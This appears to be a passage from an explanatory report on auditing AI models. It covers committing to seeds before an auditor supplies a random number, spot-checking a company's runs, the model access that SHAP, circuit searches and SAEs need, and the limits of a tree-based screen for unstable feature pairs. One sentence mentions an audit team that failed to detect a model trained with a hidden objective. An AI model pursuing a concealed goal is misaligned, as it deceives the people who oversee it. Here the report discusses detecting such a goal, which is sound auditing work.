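A company and an auditor can prevent this by fixing the model, code and settings before they generate the seeds. The company first publishes a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model, code and settings files. The auditor then supplies a random number, and the code generates every seed from it. The company can't select favourable seeds because it didn't know the number when it published the hash, and it can't edit the files afterwards without changing the hash. If the company doesn't trust the auditor, they can take the number from a public lottery draw held after the company publishes the hash.

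The auditor should also repeat some of the company's runs. If the company altered six of 59 results, a random sample of ten would include at least one altered result 69% of the time. Rounding differences between chips could change the scores slightly, so the auditor needs to set a tolerance beforehand.

An auditor's access to the model determines which tests are possible. SHAP needs only the model's outputs and suitable background data, so an outside auditor can run it without seeing the weights. Circuit searches and SAEs require access to the model's internals. If a company won't share the weights, the auditor could send code to run on the company's computers, but would have to trust that the company ran it on the right model. Team 4's failure suggests that prompts and answers alone may not be enough to find a hidden objective, although its members also came from outside Anthropic and may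 have had different experience from the other teams.

SHAP is fast enough to run 59 times. At the speed Hwang and colleagues report, 59 runs for Alice would take a little over nine minutes on one chip, and 59 runs for each of 200 applicants would take about 31 hours. Training 59 SAEs on a large language model takes far more compute. An auditor who can train only 14 could still test for 80% agreement, but should not describe the result as meeting a 95% threshold.

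A first screen of five runs can save money by rejecting weak claims before the full test. If 95% of runs support a claim, two or more disagreements in five runs would happen only about 2% of the time, so that result is a good reason to stop. One disagreement would happen 20% of the time, so it is inconclusive. If all five runs support the claim, the full test is still needed.

Caraker and colleagues offer a screen that needs only one boosted-tree model. It counts how many trees split on each of two correlated features and flags the pair if the two counts are too close. On the breast-cancer data, it flagged 49 of 435 pairs, and 46 of those were unstable. But it caught only 27% of the unstable pairs, so it missed about 120. Roughly a third of the pairs it did not flag were unstable, compared with 39% of all pairs.

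The workflow treats SHAP results from a single model as reliable if the screen flags nothing, but the screen's low detection rate doesn't support that. Flags are also less reliable on datasets with many features, where only 48–67% of flagged pairs were unstable. An auditor can use the screen to decide which pairs to test first, but still needs retrained models before claiming that the order of the remaining pairs is stable.
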